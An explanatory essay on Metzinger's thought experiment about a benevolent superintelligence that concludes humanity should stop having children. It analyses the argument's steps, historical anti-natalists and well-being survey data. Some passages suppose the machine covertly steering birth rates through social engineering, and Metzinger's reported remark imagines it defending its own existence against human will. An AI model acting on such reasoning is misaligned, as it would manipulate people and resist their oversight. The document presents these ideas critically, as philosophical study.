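# Benevolent artificial anti-natalism: a superintelligence that concludes, out of compassion, that humanity should stop having children

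## Anti-natalism and the ethics of extinction

Benevolent artificial anti-natalism is a thought experiment about a machine that is far more intelligent than any human, wishes people well, and concludes that they should stop having children. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed it in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) as a tool for thinking about the ethics of artificial intelligence. Such a machine might advise humanity to let itself die out, or steer it that way. Whether people should be horrified, grateful or suspicious depends largely on older disputes about whether it can be wrong to create a person and whether the end of humanity would be a loss if nobody were harmed in the process.

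### What anti-natalists claim

Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new people, or new sentient beings in general, into existence is wrong or bad. These are different claims. A deer that gives birth in a hard winter does nothing wrong, because deer are not moral agents, but an anti-natalist may still think it would have been better if the fawn had never lived.

Häyry and Sukenick (2024) point out in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* that "anti-natalism" has no settled definition. French dictionaries apply the word to policies for lowering the birth rate, and a government can want fewer births for a decade without believing that birth harms anyone. Häyry and Sukenick would call a doctrine that condemns only some births, or condemns births only for a time, "selective pronatalism".

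Anti-natalists also disagree about their reasons. Some object that nobody can ask a child's permission to create it. David Benatar, the best-known contemporary defender, relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Häyry and Sukenick, also anti-natalists, find this argument incomprehensible and are unconvinced by the claim that all lives are of poor quality. They accept that having children gives people's lives meaning, but argue that it does so only because adults manipulate the young into that outlook before they can judge it for themselves.

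Pro-mortalism goes further, holding that it is also better for those who already exist to die. Both ideas appear in a Greek story that Plutarch took from Aristotle, in which King Midas asks Silenus, the companion of the wine god, what is most worth having. Silenus answers that the best thing is not to be born and the next best is to die as quickly as possible. Most anti-natalists accept the first half and reject the second. Death frustrates a living person's plans and, usually, a strong wish to go on living, but before conception there is nobody whose wishes could be frustrated. On this account, a life might be too bad to start but still good enough to continue. The position needs defending, particularly by an anti-natalist who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies.

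Neither view is a call for killing, since someone can believe that death would be better for people and also that nobody may impose it on them. Metzinger writes that anti-natalists generally do not demand the active killing of anyone, and he takes their position to imply that humanity should end its own existence peacefully. Benatar likewise distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, brought about by people having no more children. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) finds almost no advocates of murdering everyone apart from the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmentalist group that wants humanity exterminated for the sake of the biosphere.

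### How much suffering counts

Metzinger's machine reaches its conclusion by weighing suffering, which places it close to negative utilitarianism, the view that we ought to minimise suffering and give little or no weight to creating happiness. Suppose a life contains an amount of happiness *H* and an amount of suffering *S*, and that one scale can measure both (a large assumption). A classical utilitarian values the life at *H* − *S*. A moderate negative utilitarian multiplies the suffering by some factor *k* greater than 1 and values it at *H* − *kS*. A strict negative utilitarian ignores happiness and values it at −*S*. A life with 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering is therefore worth +6 on the classical view, −2 on the moderate view if *k* is 3, and −4 on the strict view.

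Strict negative utilitarianism favours extinction because it counts only suffering, so no life scores above zero and an empty world scores exactly zero. Häyry and Sukenick think that this association with a duty to die out has helped bring utilitarianism as a whole into relative disgrace. Taken alone, the view would also favour painlessly killing everybody at least as much as ending births, so an anti-natalist who rejects killing has to add something to it, such as a right to life, or argue from different premises.

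Negative utilitarianism belongs to a wider family of views called suffering-focused ethics. People who hold these views give special priority to preventing suffering, but many of them also care about rights, promises or fairness. Not all of them have reason to want humanity to go extinct. Even a strict negative utilitarian, for instance, might want humanity to survive if people could one day relieve the suffering of wild animals.

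### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in every domain of interest. It might do so through speed alone. Torres imagines a machine that processes information millions of times faster than a brain, so that the moment someone takes to reach down and unplug it would seem to last centuries. A superintelligence might also have concepts that no human brain can form, just as no dog can form the concept of a stock market. Torres doubts the common arguments that such a machine is likely to destroy us, and uses the case only to test ethical theories. Metzinger includes moral reasoning among the domains in which the machine excels, and in his scenario people have already acknowledged that it is a better moral thinker than they are.

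Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what people want, would want on reflection, or ought to want. These standards can conflict. For example, a couple might want a child but would change their minds if they knew everything the child would go through and could think about it without bias. A machine that helped them conceive would serve their present wishes, while one that talked them out of it would serve their extrapolated values, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought better. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realists, who deny that there are any, disagree about whether there is some further truth about what the couple *ought* to want.

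Metzinger sides with the anti-realists. He stipulates that his scenario involves no alignment problem, meaning that the machine fully respects our interests and the values we originally gave it. It looks for the best way to make our moral intuitions consistent. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor describes the machine as an aid to ethical deliberation that might understand our values more deeply than we can. Both descriptions fit extrapolated values far better than present wishes, since most people who want children would not feel that a machine had respected their interests by concluding that no one should have them.

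### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

If everyone took the machine's advice, humanity would die out. Whether that would be bad depends partly on a distinction Torres draws between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct, the state of there being no humans. A person can similarly dread dying without dreading being dead, or the reverse. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad insofar as it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will, but people disagree about what else matters in judging extinction.

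- On an **equivalence view**, there is nothing to add: extinction is bad only in so far as the process is bad. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered for it, nothing bad would have happened.
- On a **further-loss view**, the absence of humanity is a loss in itself, beyond any harm done in the process. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
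- On a **pro-extinctionist view**, it would be better if humanity no longer existed, whatever one thinks of the ways of getting there. Benatar holds this, and so did some of the nineteenth-century pessimists.

Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that grows steadily worse as it kills more and more people. When the last person dies, the badness levels off for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists, and falls for pro-extinctionists. If humanity instead died out peacefully by having no children, nobody would be killed. Apart from any suffering among the last generations, the three camps would then disagree only about how good or bad a world without people would be.

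Anti-natalism does not settle whether human extinction would be bad. Someone who objects to procreation because a child cannot consent to it may still think that a world without people would be worse. The word "human" is also ambiguous. Some philosophers count as human any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, so in their sense humanity would not be extinct if the right sort of machine survived. The narrower sense of extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*, is the relevant one for whether people should keep having children.

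### Three forerunners

Three European writers imagined a deliberate end to humanity, or to the world, long before anyone imagined a machine that would recommend it. Philipp Mainländer, the pen name of the German writer Philipp Batz (1841–1876), did so in *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876). His case rests on a cosmology in which a single unity, which he called God, existed before the world and wanted not to exist. God's power could not destroy itself directly, so God broke up into a world of many things, all running down towards nothing. In *Pessimismus, Egoismus, Sozialdemokratie*, a scholarly study of the book, Gräfrath (1996) finds that Mainländer mixes the thesis that non-being is better than being with the thesis that humanity is in fact moving from being to non-being. Even if the second thesis were true, it would not support the first, because the direction in which the world is heading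 does not show that anyone should help it along.

Celibacy is central to Mainländer's ethics because he believed that parents live on in their children, so that whatever happens to the children happens to the parents too, and anyone who has a child prolongs their own exposure to suffering. Gräfrath calls this idea of personal identity fairly crazy, noting that a child is biologically no more closely related to a parent than siblings are, on average, to each other. Mainländer also did not keep anti-natalism separate from pro-mortalism. As Torres reports, he wanted everyone to refuse to have children but thought that some might also choose suicide, and he took his own life at 34, just after the book came out.

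One of Mainländer's arguments does not depend on his cosmology. He imagined a perfect state in which poverty has gone, machines do the heavy labour, and citizens spend only a few hours a day supervising them. Medicine abolishes the pain of birth, then disease, then the frailty of old age. People would still die, and he claimed that until then they would feel a dreadful emptiness. His evidence was the testimony of four eminent men (Buddha, Solomon, Goethe and Alexander von Humboldt), which Gräfrath rightly thinks cannot establish anything about people in general. A single person who looks back on life and prefers having lived would refute the general claim. Mainländer could have replied that such people do not know how unhappy they are, but Gräfrath thinks that even he found this too implausible. Mainländer instead appealed to the changeability of life and to his belief that parents live on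 in their children, so that anyone who escapes misery now will meet it in their descendants. Metzinger's machine does hold that people suffer more than they realise, and it can support this claim with its superior knowledge of human minds.

Eduard von Hartmann (1842–1906) published his *Philosophy of the Unconscious* seven years before Mainländer's book. Ethics of Suicide, an online archive hosted by the University of Utah, reprints part of it in an 1893 English translation. Hartmann thought that a blind will caused the world to exist and that reason determined what it is like, which made it the best of all possible worlds but still worse than none. In his account, reason cannot stop the will directly, so it produces conscious beings, who over the ages recognize one hope of happiness after another as an illusion. He expressly rejected extinction through sexual abstinence because the world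 would then return to its state just before the first human being, and the Unconscious would take the next opportunity to produce a similar creature. He also condemned individual suicide as both selfish and useless.

Eduard von Hartmann hoped that humanity, at the height of civilisation, would perform a single common act that ended all willing and, with it, the whole cosmos. This would be possible only when most of the spirit active in the world was concentrated in humanity, when people were so convinced of the misery of existence that the longing for painlessness governed what they did, and when the peoples of the earth could communicate well enough to make the decision at the same moment. Until then, he thought, everybody should throw themselves into life and progress. Few readers now will believe that a shared decision could end the cosmos. But his objection to gradual extinction largely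 holds without the metaphysics, because a planet without people would still have animals that feel pain, and evolution might produce another species that reflects on its pain as we do.

The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe (1933), in *The Last Messiah*, based his pessimism on human consciousness rather than a cosmic will. His essay begins with a Stone Age hunter who feels a kinship in suffering with the animals at a waterhole and dies there without having shot any. Zapffe argued that human consciousness is an overgrown organ, like the antlers that were thought to have doomed certain prehistoric deer. It makes people aware of their own death and the suffering of billions, and it makes them demand a justice that nature does not supply. He thought they stay sane by limiting what they are conscious of. They dismiss disturbing thoughts (isolation), attach themselves to fixed points such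 as church, state or career (anchoring), keep their attention busy (distraction), or turn the pain into art (sublimation). Zapffe classed his own essay as sublimation, remarking that he was not suffering but filling pages for a journal.

At the end of Zapffe's essay, a prophet called the last Messiah tells people to "be infertile and let the earth be silent after ye". This reverses God's command in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply (Blog of the APA, 2022). A mob led by pacifier makers and midwives then kills him. Under Zapffe's theory, their fury is a defence against panic, and so is the contentment of people who never think about the matter. This makes the theory hard to test, because Zapffe can count both rage at the prophet and indifference to him as support.

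## Metzinger's scenario, step by step

Metzinger gives a message similar to that of Zapffe's prophet to a machine whose judgment people have already accepted as better than their own, whereas the mob that kills the prophet has no special reason to think he is right. Metzinger published the scenario on 7 August 2017 on Edge, an American website for essays by scientists and philosophers. Edge dated the page 8.7.17, with the month first, which some later citations misread as 8 July. Gloor, whose reply came out the same month, wrote the date with the day first, as 7.8.2017.

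Metzinger tells the scenario in a few paragraphs, as a story about what the machine knows and works out. Laid out as an argument, it has fourteen steps.

1. A superintelligence exists whose knowledge and general intelligence have irrevocably overtaken humanity's, and people acknowledge it as an authority on both facts and ethics. (Stipulation)
2. It is benevolent and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it, so "there is no value alignment problem". (Stipulation)
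3. One of our highest values is to maximise happiness in all sentient beings. (Empirical claim about what people value)
4. Sentient beings on Earth experience suffering and frustrated preferences much more often than they could ever discover, and evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems. (Empirical claim)
5. Human beings are therefore unable to act in their own enlightened best interest. (Inference from 4)
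6. Biological creatures almost never achieve a positive or even a neutral balance over their lives. (Empirical claim that contains a value judgment)
7. Suffering is not a mirror image of happiness. It carries a much stronger urgency for change, together with a sense of losing control and of the self coming apart. (Empirical claim about experience)
8. People widely feel that it is more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy or neutral person happier. (Empirical claim about moral intuitions)
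9. We therefore hold, without knowing it, a value even higher than maximising happiness, which is to minimise suffering in all sentient creatures. (Inference from 7 and 8 to a value claim)
10. In its current environment, the machine ought to minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. (Value claim, inferred from 2, 6 and 9)
11. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence. (Conceptual claim)
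12. Non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet. (Inference from 6, 10 and 11)
13. Evolved creatures cannot see this because of existence bias, a built-in drive to prolong one's existence that distorts any judgment of whether existence is worth it. (Empirical claim)
14. The machine "decides to act benevolently". (Decision)

### Which steps carry the weight

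The opening stipulations rule out the first objections most people would raise. Nobody in the story can say that the machine has its facts wrong or that its idea of ethics is cold and inhuman, because everyone has agreed that it is the better scientist and the better moral thinker. Its discoveries about suffering are also true within the story, since Metzinger writes that it "knows" them. Outside the story, he grants that the premise about hidden suffering might be false, and that meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might one day make it false for us. At most, the essay supports the claim that a superior and well-meaning mind would arrive at anti-natalism if it made these discoveries.

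The conditional still needs the claim that almost no creature reaches even a neutral balance. This is much stronger than the claim that people suffer more than they realize. Someone who believes she is miserable for one hour in ten, and is really miserable for two, may still have a good life. Hidden suffering helps the argument by discrediting the obvious evidence against the stronger claim, which is that most people say they are glad to be alive.

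The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes a taxi ride in Brussels in the autumn of 2017 during which he suggested that evolution would have led our brains to find life worth living however much we suffered. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker objected that it seems impossible for people to be mistaken about whether they feel well or are suffering. Metzinger had begun to defend Häggström's idea when the ride ended, and he later referred Häggström to his own essay on suffering. That essay (Metzinger, 2013) describes a "cognitive scotoma", a systematic blind spot, in philosophers and scientists who study consciousness but largely ignore suffering. In his later scenario, every creature with a nervous system has such a blind spot.

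Whether a life is negative on balance also cannot be a purely empirical question, because the machine must decide how much a unit of suffering counts against a unit of happiness. A life with 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering turns from good to bad once suffering counts for more than 2.5 times as much as happiness, and no brain scan can show whether the right weight is above or below 2.5. Metzinger leaves open what metric the machine would use, whether it would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority, and whether it would deny the value of happiness altogether.

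He does suggest why the weight might be high. The Swiss philosopher Bruno Contestabile has discussed a "negative welfare hypothesis", on which no world has positive total welfare and the contrary impression comes from a distorted view of life's risks and benefits. Metzinger attributes the distortion to existence bias and expects that, without it, suffering would count for far more than it does in surveys of well-being. This confuses how much people suffer with how much their suffering matters. A person who has forgotten most of last year's toothache underestimates how much she suffered. Reminding her corrects the estimate, but even when she remembers the pain vividly, she may still think the rest of the year made up for it.

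The machine's main conclusion about our values also doesn't follow from the evidence in the story. Metzinger writes that the machine "logically concludes" that minimising suffering is an implicit higher value. A nurse who treats a patient in pain before fetching a better pudding for a comfortable one shares the intuition that suffering is more urgent, but she need not believe that it would have been better if neither patient had been born. Her priorities support giving suffering extra weight, but not giving up the aim of happiness.

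The best defence of this step is that people often learn what they value from what they do. A man may sincerely believe that his career comes first until a friend points out that he has turned down every promotion that would have taken him away from his family. The machine has far more behaviour to study, and Metzinger says that it uncovers rankings among our values that we are unaware of. But that behaviour also includes having children, mostly in the knowledge that those children will suffer. The machine attributes this to bias, yet it treats the feeling of urgency as a guide to our deepest values. Both are products of evolution, so it would need a reason to trust one over the other.

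The claim that nobody can suffer from not existing is much easier to defend. Metzinger had already made it in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he argued that possible persons, like people in dreamless sleep, in a coma or under anaesthesia, cannot suffer because suffering requires conscious experience. The machine's next step, that non-existence serves the interests of future beings, is harder to defend because someone who never exists does not obviously have any interests.

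### Who would stop existing

The scope of the conclusion changes during the essay. The findings about suffering cover all sentient beings on Earth, including mice, but the verdict about non-existence covers "self-conscious beings". Metzinger says anti-natalism implies that humanity should end its own existence, and near the close he imagines the machine urging us to end the "ugly biological bootstrap-phase on this planet". Gloor reads the verdict more narrowly, as applying to biological existence, at least in its current form, and to bringing more minds *like us* into the world.

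These differences matter because human childlessness would leave most of the suffering in place. Metzinger makes this point about a happier alternative, in which the machine changes our minds instead. Even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", he writes, an ocean of self-conscious animals would still surround them, and even a superintelligence probably couldn't liberate those animals. The same holds if humanity dies out. A machine whose highest aim is to minimise suffering in all sentient creatures would therefore still have suffering to reduce after the last human death, or else have a reason to want some people around to help the animals.

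In computing, a "bootstrap" is a small program that starts a machine and loads a larger one. The phrase suggests that non-biological minds might follow us, but Metzinger does not assume they would be happy. He has argued for years for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificial consciousness, because it might recklessly increase suffering. He counts suffering in "negative self-model moments", which occur whenever a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. Software that can copy itself could multiply such moments enormously. He asks whether the superintelligence in his story would have solved the problem of suffering for itself, but does not answer.

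### After the decision

Metzinger's scenario ends when the machine decides to act benevolently, and he never says what it does next. In the discussion that follows, he imagines it presenting its research "gently and kindly", revealing how existence bias works in our brains, and trying to convince us that we should bring biological life to a peaceful close. He does not describe it using force or secretly lowering the birth rate.

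Metzinger's essay does not describe the machine plotting to end human reproduction, so objections that assume deception or force do not apply to his scenario. Such a plot would still be a plausible addition. Early in the story, the machine already helps people with political counselling and "optimal social engineering", and a system that designs tax policy, housing and schools can affect how many children people have without forbidding anything. The machine has also concluded that human beings are unable to act in their own best interest, which would give a benevolent adviser a motive to arrange outcomes for them instead of only giving advice.

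### What Metzinger wants from the story

Metzinger calls the scenario a cognitive tool for keeping an important public debate from turning shallow. He insists that it is not a prediction, and he gives it no date or probability. In 2017, people who worried about advanced AI mostly feared that a machine might acquire goals incompatible with human survival, or might pursue the goals we gave it with unforeseen results. Metzinger wanted to consider a case in which neither happens, and we are horrified even though the machine understands us, wishes us well and makes no technical error.

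Metzinger claims to have shown that a purely ethical anti-natalism in a superior moral agent is conceivable, meaning that one can describe it without contradiction. This is a low bar, because one can just as consistently describe a benevolent superintelligence that studies the same creatures and tells them to have more children. The scenario is useful because Metzinger uses it to ask how we would argue against the machine if it kindly showed us its results. He adds that the machine might also find that both happiness and suffering have grown over the course of evolution but suffering has grown faster, so that the totals get steadily worse. Anyone who wants to resist the machine's conclusion has to say which step fails, and people who have never thought about the value of their own existence may have no answer ready.

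Metzinger is also interested in the debate about AI because it "throws us back on ourselves" and makes us follow our own moral intuitions to their conclusions. Many people say that preventing misery matters more than adding to the joys of the fortunate, but few have asked what else that view might commit them to. Metzinger also suggests that what we call compassion may be a very high form of intelligence, which would make the machine's verdict harder to dismiss.

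### Correct conclusions without moral facts

As an anti-realist, Metzinger holds that normative sentences are neither true nor false and that there is no hidden fact that one should minimise suffering. The machine works only from people's existing intuitions, such as that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and is not a "postbiotic priest or artificial saint" with access to higher truths.

Yet in the story the machine "correctly concludes" that human beings cannot act in their own enlightened best interest. If a sentence has no truth-value, nobody can be correct in asserting it. Metzinger can reply that this particular conclusion is not normative. Suppose a man smokes forty cigarettes a day but also wants to see his grandchildren grow up, and would put the grandchildren first if he thought about it. His smoking works against what he most cares about, and that is a fact about his lungs and his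 psychology. His doctor can be right about it without believing in moral facts. If "best interest" means whatever best fits a person's own values once they have sorted them out, the machine's conclusion can be correct in the same way.

A doctor can tell a smoker his true priorities only if there is a definite answer to how the smoker would sort out his conflicting ones. If he would choose his grandchildren after a talk with his daughter but cigarettes after an evening with his friends, the doctor is partly choosing his priorities for him. Requiring consistency does not help much, because a woman who believes both that children are a blessing and that nobody may impose suffering on another person can remove the conflict by giving up either belief. Metzinger writes of the machine seeking "an optimal way" to make our intuitions consistent, but an anti-realist needs to explain what makes one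 way better than another. Gloor makes a similar complaint when he calls the set-up underdetermined.

The machine's claim that we fail to act on our values is therefore better supported than its claim that minimising suffering is the highest of them, since most people would deny that they rank their values this way. A moral realist could say that the machine has found a truth which everyone happens to dislike. Metzinger has given up that option, so any authority the machine has in ethics must come from values that are in some sense already ours. But he also holds that most people are too biased ever to accept its insight, however good the arguments. Someone less sympathetic could say that if people would reject a value after hearing the best possible case for it, that is fairly good evidence that they do not hold it.

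### The declaration of war

Despite his disclaimers, Metzinger makes one prediction. He finds it easy to foresee that *Homo sapiens* would immediately declare war on such a superintelligence, and probably also on one that offered to rebuild our minds so that life became worth living. He writes that a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or merely saw no reason to go on. Humans differ because survival is the default goal built into their nervous systems.

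Metzinger does not claim to know how existence bias works. He mentions a proposal by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that we predict our own future existence and then act on the world to gather evidence that the prediction was right. He wonders whether the sense of being a self is such a self-fulfilling prophecy, and connects it with what the Buddha called *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence. He thinks that explaining the mechanism would be a major achievement, but that philosophers would still have to say what it means.

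War does not follow from the bias as Metzinger defines it. He says we will do almost anything to prolong *our own* existence, but the machine's advice to stay childless shortens nobody's life. For war to follow, the bias would have to extend to people's children or their species, roughly as Mainländer believed that parents live on in their offspring. Alternatively, people might suspect that the machine will not stop at advice. That fear would be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the opening of the story, where everybody acknowledges the machine as an authority in ethics. People often ignore advisers they trust, such as doctors, but they rarely fight them.

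### The German version

The Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* printed an edited German version on 2 December 2017 under the headline *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* ("the compassionate superintelligence that creates evil"). The headline seems to reverse a line in Goethe's *Faust*, where Mephistopheles introduces himself as part of a power that always wills evil and always creates good. It prejudges whether the machine's conclusion is evil, since Metzinger (2017) never calls it that in the article.

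The German text makes the same argument, with some changes of detail. It adds that an anti-natalist would call procreation immoral because it increases the total amount of suffering in the world. The machine in the English text aims to minimise both pain and frustrated preferences, while the one in the German text aims to minimise only painful and unpleasant conscious states. Metzinger also lists four necessary conditions for suffering: consciousness, a self-model, a negative state, and a system that is stuck to its self-model because it cannot experience that model *as* a model. The last condition explains why he associates relief from suffering with a selfless form of awareness.

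This version predicts "total war" where the English predicts war, and adds that the superintelligence would of course know about this risk in advance. If it wants to reduce suffering and knows that its well-meant advice will start a war, giving the advice may cause more misery than keeping silent. It might wait, try to prepare people first, or decide that being open is no longer benevolent. Metzinger raises the problem in one sentence, then turns to the nature of the survival drive.

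The German version also offers the scenario as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we find no trace of other technically advanced civilisations if, as some people argue, the universe probably contains many. Metzinger does not spell out the solution, but presumably each civilisation builds a superintelligence that accepts the case against existence, and the civilisation then dies out.

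This answer to Fermi's question has a gap. The biological creatures would be gone, but their machines would remain, and a machine that cared about suffering everywhere would have a motive to travel to other planets and prevent it there. We might expect to see signs of that too. The answer works only if the machines also destroy themselves or stay on their home planets undetected. Metzinger claims that a rational superintelligence would have no problem with self-destruction, so the machines might destroy themselves, but they would first have to regard their work as finished. Almost every civilisation would also have to die out this way, including those that declared war on their advisers. If even a few survived and settled the galaxy, we would again have to explain why we see no sign of them.

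### Reception and later remarks

Edge listed the environmental scholar Jennifer Jacquet and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey as respondents to the essay. Gloor's reply took the scenario as Metzinger had intended it, as a way to look at human existence from a greater distance. *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety*, published in the online magazine Quillette in January 2018, gave it a more alarming reading. It presents the scenario as the strongest "pure" rationale against building artificial general intelligence, a machine capable of the full range of human reasoning. The rationale is "pure" because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake or having bad intentions. The article argues that even a perfect moral machine would put us at immense risk of non-existence.

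Metzinger did not claim that the risk is immense. He did not estimate the scenario's probability, and a mere possibility does not establish an immense risk. The Quillette essay reduces the scenario to three assumptions: that human morality is hopelessly hypocritical, that living things have an existence bias, and that the harms of suffering outweigh the benefits of happiness. It rightly identifies the last as the weak point, calling it the hardest to prove, and objects that Metzinger side-steps the evidence and makes the claim feel self-evident by describing what suffering is like. This objection is partly unfair, since Metzinger says openly that his empirical premise may be false. But much of his essay's persuasive force comes from descriptions of urgency and loss of control, which convey what suffering is like rather than how much of it there is.

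Metzinger still lists both versions on his website in 2026. He returned to some of the ideas behind them in the Sentience Institute podcast episode *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022). He said that existence bias makes human beings keep themselves alive and suffering even when it is not in their best interest. He granted the beauty of what biological evolution has produced, but described evolution as a suffering explosion that has already happened and warned against starting a second one in machines. He also repeated that a perfectly rational machine could end its own existence without fear of death.

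But he then described a machine that would respect itself as a genuine moral subject and demand that humans respect it too. If they threatened it, it might conclude that it had a duty to defend its superior moral intelligence, and therefore to keep existing even against their will. Metzinger called this a logical possibility and "really science fiction", and compared it to people who kill because they feel morally superior. An anti-natalist machine that saw itself this way would not simply switch itself off when humanity declared war.

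## Do lives hold more suffering than people believe?

Metzinger only stipulates in his story that biological creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance over their lives. The most direct way to check this is to ask people how they feel, and psychologists have asked many thousands. Their answers are much more favourable to life than the machine's verdict, though perhaps less favourable than most people would guess. But Metzinger argues that evolution has made such answers unreliable.

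### Would you live this moment again?

In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) imagines an afterlife with no new experiences. People choose moments from their lives, and after death these moments replay in random order for eternity. He wanted to know how many moments people would choose.

Metzinger tried the question on a group of advanced philosophy students in Mainz. For a week, a server sent each student ten text messages a day at random times. After each message, the student decided whether to take the moment just before it into the afterlife. The students chose between 0 and 36 moments each, with an average of 11.8, which Metzinger gives as almost 31 per cent. Since 11.8 is 17 per cent of 70 signals, the higher figure presumably leaves out signals that students missed or ignored, which would mean they answered a little over half. In a second study, he asked instead whether the student would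 like to relive the last moment in this life. The share fell slightly, to just over 28 per cent.

Metzinger describes these as exploratory pilot studies whose data cannot count as significant. He does not say how many students took part, and philosophy students are not a representative sample of humanity. For comparison, *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being* reviews 53 studies that used phones in this way, with a median sample of 97 people.

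Metzinger was at least as interested in the students' reactions as in the numbers. The low scores surprised all of them, and many tried to explain the results away. One said that a doctoral thesis adds more meaning to life than passing pleasures do. Others said that most of their moments were neutral, or that a good life depends on its peaks. Metzinger calls these replies "cognitive confabulations". Some may have been, but they are also respectable philosophical positions, and a student who had always believed that achievement matters more than pleasure was not confabulating. Metzinger could have told the two apart by asking the students what makes a life good before the study as well as after it.

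His question also sets a high bar. Even in the version without eternity, "no" can mean that a moment was bad, neutral, or pleasant but not worth repeating. A student who is tying her shoes on the way to meet a friend may feel perfectly well and still not want to tie them again. The afterlife version gives her reason to be even stricter. Because the list replays for ever, every mildly pleasant moment on it takes up time that her best moments could have filled. She might be happiest with a single moment on the list, provided that it never grew stale. Few of the students seem to have reasoned this way, since removing eternity from the question did not lead them to choose more moments.

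Metzinger thinks few moments are neutral. In his view, most human suffering is undramatic and consists of slight boredom, mild bodily discomfort or a vague worry about the future. He thinks people have given up trying to escape these states, so they call them "neutral" when they mean "default". This is plausible for some moments, such as those in a dull meeting. But people also stop noticing mild pleasures. Someone who can breathe freely again after a week of flu may realise that breathing was pleasant before the illness too. Metzinger could reply that this is only relief, but he would still need evidence that the feelings people overlook are mostly bad.

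### How people feel from hour to hour

The results look much better in larger studies that ask people what they are feeling. *Emotions in Everyday Life* (Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet, 2015) used a smartphone app to track the emotions of more than 11,000 people in real time. Participants felt at least one emotion 90 per cent of the time. Joy was the most frequent, followed by love and anxiety, and people felt positive emotions 2.5 times as often as negative ones.

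According to *Measuring affect dynamics*, a paper on methods for studying emotion, people report mixed feelings roughly a third of the time. A father watching his daughter walk into school for the first time may report both love and anxiety, and counting his emotions does not show which is stronger.

Such counts also leave out how strong the feelings are. For *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, researchers signalled participants seven times a day for 14 days and collected 10,667 reports. Participants rated each emotion from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a large extent"). On average, they were mildly happy (2.05) and felt very little sadness (1.34), fear (1.12) or anger (1.11). Metzinger could point out that tiredness averaged 1.83, and that the questionnaire had no item for boredom or vague worry, which he thinks make up much of human suffering.

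None of these figures shows where good experience ends and bad experience begins. In the Harvard psychology dissertation *Happiness from the Bottom Up*, Killingsworth (2012) tried to find that boundary by classifying episodes in people's everyday lives as positive or negative in absolute terms. People experienced roughly 40 per cent of their time as negative. After offsetting the bad episodes against the good ones, Killingsworth found that life was a net positive, "but only moderately so".

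In an unpublished survey by Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene, 8,500 people wrote down at random times what they were doing and said whether they would skip to the end of it if they could. The activity would still get done, but they would not experience doing it. Someone making tea, for example, could blink and find herself drinking it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the survey in a passage reprinted in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip*.

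Participants would have skipped 40 per cent of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60 per cent of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants the bad outweighed the good. MacAskill notes that the sample was somewhat wealthier and better educated than average. The survey may share data with the dissertation, which also reports 40 per cent, so the two should probably not count as independent confirmation.

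Skipping is closer to the machine's question than reliving is, because it compares an experience with no experience. If the Mainz students were like the people in the survey, they would have refused to relive 69 per cent of their moments but would have skipped only 40 per cent. The difference, 29 per cent, would be moments worth having once but not twice. Even 40 per cent may overstate the share of bad moments, because people may want to skip some out of impatience. A passenger on a long flight may want to skip to the beach without considering that she would be giving up eight hours of conscious life.

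The survey's average is positive, but not by much. Suppose a person's good experiences add up to 100 and her bad ones to 60. Her balance is +40, but it would be negative if suffering counted for more than about 1.7 times as much as happiness, or if the two counted equally but she had underestimated her suffering by more than that factor.

### Where zero lies on the ladder

National surveys usually ask people to judge their lives as a whole rather than how they feel from moment to moment. The Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 150 countries, asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022, last revised 2026) gives the global average as 5.3 for 2005 to 2011, 5.1 by 2019, and 5.4 for 2023 to 2025.

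How people judge their lives can differ from how they feel day to day. Earlier research, for example, suggested that feelings stop improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, while people's ratings of their lives keep rising. Higher earners might therefore rate their lives more highly without feeling any better from day to day. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) disputes that feelings level off, based on more than a million real-time reports.

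An average of 5.4 is mildly positive only if step 5 is neutral, and the ladder has no defined neutral point. The middle of a scale is neutral only if its two ends are equally far from neutral. If the best outcome of a bet is winning £1,000 and the worst is losing £3,000, the halfway point is a loss of £1,000. Similarly, if the worst possible life is much worse than the best possible life is good, step 5 is bad. But a comfortable Dane may imagine her worst possible life as a lonely one on a low income, and then her 5 could be quite pleasant.

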